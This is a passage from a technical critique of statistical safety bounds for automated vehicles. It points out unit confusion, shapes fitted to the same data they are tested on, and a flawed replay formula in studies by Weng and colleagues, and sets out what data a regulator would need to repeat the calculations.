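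1 − exp(ln(0.001) / 2,036) = 0.0034,

which matches the published rate, so that rate is per mile. The bound from the new method, 0.000057, is per step. It is 59 times smaller, not ten thousand times, and for the other two collision-free logs in the table the ratios are 25 and 67.

For a log without exits, each figure is close to 6.9 divided by a count, because ln(0.001) is about −6.9. One count is in miles and the other in steps, so their ratio is the number of steps in a mile, and the two results are the same when converted to the same unit. A ratio of 59 corresponds to one step every 27 metres, about a second of motorway driving.

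The published column of bounds in the 13-dimensional study probably has the wrong scale. The bound for cars is given as 4 in 100 million per step, about 1/500,000 of the mileage rate. A bound that small would require about 170 million steps in 537 kilometres, or one every 3 millimetres. Even at the slowest speed in the study, the drone would have had to film more than 5,000 frames a second.

### A shape that fits its own data

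The shape encloses every safe state in the log, so every transition between safe states stays inside it, however the car drove. If there were no collisions, N is the length of the log, and the bound doesn't measure the quality of the driving.

This explains most of the difference between cars and trucks. The bound for trucks is 5.2 times higher, and Weng and colleagues conclude that truck drivers behave more dangerously. But highD contains 5.9 times as much driving by cars, and slower vehicles take more steps per kilometre. The bound for trucks would have fallen if the drone had filmed them for longer. Weng and colleagues also use the result to criticise time to collision, which was slightly longer on average for trucks and so made them look safer. The example can't support that criticism if the new measure mostly reflects the amount of data.

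The same thing happens with Waymo's car. Its bound, based on 41 kilometres of driving, is 11 times higher than that of Carla's autopilot, which is based on 399 kilometres.

The proof also fails when the shape is fitted and checked on the same log. Wang and Jungers chose their region using the same sample they checked it on, but their proof depends on choosing only from a sequence of nested regions. An alpha-shape is not restricted in this way, and its boundary can bend to fit thousands of points.

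A deliberately crude example shows how far wrong the bound can be. Suppose each new state were a random point in 13 dimensions, unrelated to the one before, and we drew the smallest box that holds the first 1,000 points. In each dimension, a new point has a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside the earlier range, so it lands outside the box about 2.6% of the time. An alpha-shape around the same points lies within the box, so at least as many new points would fall outside it. Yet with N = 1,000 the formula gives a bound of 0.7%, supposedly with 99.9% confidence.

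An analyst can fix this by drawing the shape from half the trips and counting exits on the other half. The split has to be by trip, because two steps a second apart on the same trip are nearly identical.

That similarity is also a problem because the proof needs independent starting states. Shuffling the steps of one drive does not make them independent, although Weng and colleagues are right that independent transitions can be replayed in any order. A thousand steps behind the same lorry are closer to one observation than to a thousand. They accept that the independence condition may fail for highD and the Waymo data, and that the results may not represent how safe those drivers actually are. The older mileage formula has a milder version of the same weakness. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out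 that even separate miles may not be independent, since software and surroundings change, though they consider the assumption a useful approximation.

### How a car that crashed can score better

In simulated traffic, only the distant follower collided, yet it scored better than the close follower on all three measures. Its bound was lower, its density was higher and its occupancy was larger.

Density and occupancy describe only the states that remain after the analyst discards trips with collisions. A car that drives well on most trips and crashes on a few can therefore have a large, dense region.

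The bound should reflect the crashes, because transitions on a colliding trip interrupt the count. Suppose a log has 100,000 transitions, one of which is bad. In a random replay, the bad transition is equally likely to appear at any position, and sometimes only a few good ones follow it. Averaged over all orders, the bound is about 0.0007, ten times the value for a log with no bad transitions.

The formula printed in the algorithm gives a different answer. It weights a run of i good transitions at the end of the replay by

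i! (n − i)! / n!,

where n is the total number of transitions. That is the probability that one particular group of i transitions comes last, and it leaves out all the other groups that could have done so. With this weight, the log with one bad transition gets a bound of about 0.00001, and the clean log gets 0.00008. The bad transition improves the score eightfold. The published results don't settle whether the authors' own program used the printed formula, but anyone who repeats the calculation should not.

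Averaging over replays seems unnecessary because the standard formula that allows for failures uses every transition, regardless of order. For one exit in 100,000 transitions, it gives a bound of 0.00009 at the same confidence. The transitions must still be independent, and the set's shape must come from other data.

### Letting the method choose its tests

An earlier method from the same group avoids several of these problems by running its own tests instead of analysing a finished log. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, start with a large candidate region covered by small cubes. A simulator then repeats four steps:

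1. Pick a starting state at random from the region and run the car from there.
2. If the run leaves the permitted space, for example by ending in a crash, remove the starting state and the states connected to it.
3. If the run reaches a new state that the cubes don't cover, and its start was not close to a removed state, add the new state to the region.
4. Restart the count after any change, and stop once enough consecutive runs have stayed inside.

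Showing with 99% confidence that the car has at most a 0.1% chance of leaving the region takes 4,603 runs. The simulator can reset the car to any state, so the starts are independent, and the final runs test a region that earlier runs produced. Restarting the procedure with a new region weakens the guarantee somewhat, because a region that is slightly too large still has up to a 1% chance of passing each time. If the procedure tried 50 such regions, the chance that one of them passed could reach 40%. The actual chance is probably much lower, because early candidates are usually so poor that they fail almost at once.

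In Carla, the method compared an "aggressive" and a "cautious" version of the simulator's driver. The cautious driver's safe region completely contained the aggressive one's, so the method clearly ranked the cautious driver as safer. Mapping the two regions took 1,070 and 1,720 seconds of simulated time, at a looser standard of a 1% chance of leaving and 90% confidence. Weng and colleagues also traced Euro NCAP's braking tests through the safe region of a simulated car. The tests followed a few thin paths, and none brought the car near a crash.

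Weng and colleagues state that a larger safe region does not mean a safer car, and another experiment shows why. One simulated car always braked to a stop at 10 metres per second squared, while another used a normal car-following rule and had weaker brakes. With only a vehicle ahead, the hard-braking car had the larger safe region. When a vehicle was added behind, the hard-braking car had the smaller region, with a total volume of 2,099 compared with 2,178, because a car that brakes hard is dangerous to follow.

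To use this method, the tester needs either the car's software in a simulator or a track on which to set up thousands of starting states. Weng, Zhu and Redmill (2022), in *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems*, adapted the method to driver assistance systems, including the commercially available Openpilot. They reduced the number of runs by testing first near states that had already led to a crash. They note that some starting states are hard to set up on a track, such as a car closing fast on another with no gap between them, but argue that these states are so obviously dangerous that nobody needs to test them.

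All of these versions assume that the next state depends only on the present one. Real driving software may also use its memory of the last few seconds. Weng and colleagues argue that memory could only make a car safer, so the result describes the worst case. Tests by Li and colleagues partly support this, because Apollo and Carla's autopilot both did worse when restarted partway through a manoeuvre. But memory can also do harm, for instance if the car keeps following an outdated plan.

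### From single steps to whole runs

The result is much easier to interpret when it covers a whole test run instead of a single step. *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) defines a region as almost safe if a run that starts inside it has at most an ε chance of leaving before the run ends. If 6,905 independent 30-second runs all stay inside, then with 99.9% confidence at most one such run in a thousand would leave.

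The definition also includes the testing policy, the rule that determines how the other vehicles behave. A region that is safe when other vehicles drive gently may be unsafe when the vehicle ahead brakes hard, as with the distant follower. Weng and colleagues use this dependence on the policy to compare tests as well as cars, including tests of walking robots.

They also prove that if a tester knows nothing about how the car works, no order of testing reaches a given result sooner, on average over all conceivable cars, than any other. A test that is harsh for one car may be easy for another, so a tester needs some knowledge of the car to choose efficient tests.

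### Five cars on a test track

The best check of the original method is *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023), which NHTSA funded. It applied 33 safety measures to motorway recordings and to near-crashes and collisions staged on a track between 2017 and 2019. Agreement between pairs of measures averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The study calculated the almost-safe set for five of the cars tested on the track.

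| Car | Collision rate (× 10⁻⁵) | Bound on leaving, per step | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0 | 0.0028 | 0.30 |
| Car 4 | 0 | 0.0040 | 0.15 |
| Car 6 | 0.31 | 0.0164 | 0.10 |
| Car 5 | 1.99 | 0.0081 | 0.15 |
| Car 7 | 2.87 | 0.0055 | 0.15 |

The two cars that never collided have the lowest bounds, as they should. Among the three that did, the more often a car collided, the lower its bound. Car 7 collided about nine times as often as Car 6, but its bound is a third as high. Car 6 ranked safest of the five on several other measures.

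Three cars are too few to establish a pattern, and a low collision rate on a track can be luck. Still, one would expect this reversal from a measure that depends heavily on the amount of data and discards the trips that ended badly. Singh and colleagues recommend none of the measures and warn against accepting one merely because its results look reasonable in an example.

### What a regulator would need to receive

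To repeat the 2021 calculation, a regulator would need the complete log of states, with a trip number and time for each, including the trips that ended in a collision. It would also need the developer's definition of a collision or other failure, the variables with their units and ranges, the values of α and β, and the time between steps. For large logs, it would need to know how the developer split the data, because different clusters would give a different shape. Weng and colleagues divided their 13-dimensional data into clusters of at most 1,000 points and wrapped each one separately.

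Repeating the calculation would confirm the arithmetic. To judge whether the result applies to a particular city, the regulator would also need to know where and when the cars drove, which software version they ran, and how often they met the conditions left in ω, such as wet roads. The bound already reflects the mix of traffic in the log, so it needs no separate exposure weights while that mix stays the same. If the mix changes, there is no simple way to reweight the result, because the shape itself may change.

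Even without faces or camera images, a log of speeds and gaps reveals how closely a company's cars follow and how hard they brake, which a competitor could copy. Instead of the log, the developer could give the regulator only the set's boundary, as a list of corner points. Submitting the boundary before a new round of driving begins would prevent the developer from adjusting it after seeing the results. An independent recorder would then note whether each trip stayed inside the set. If 2,995 trips passed without an exit, and they were a fair sample of the service, they would show with 95% confidence that the cars leave the set on at most one trip in a thousand.
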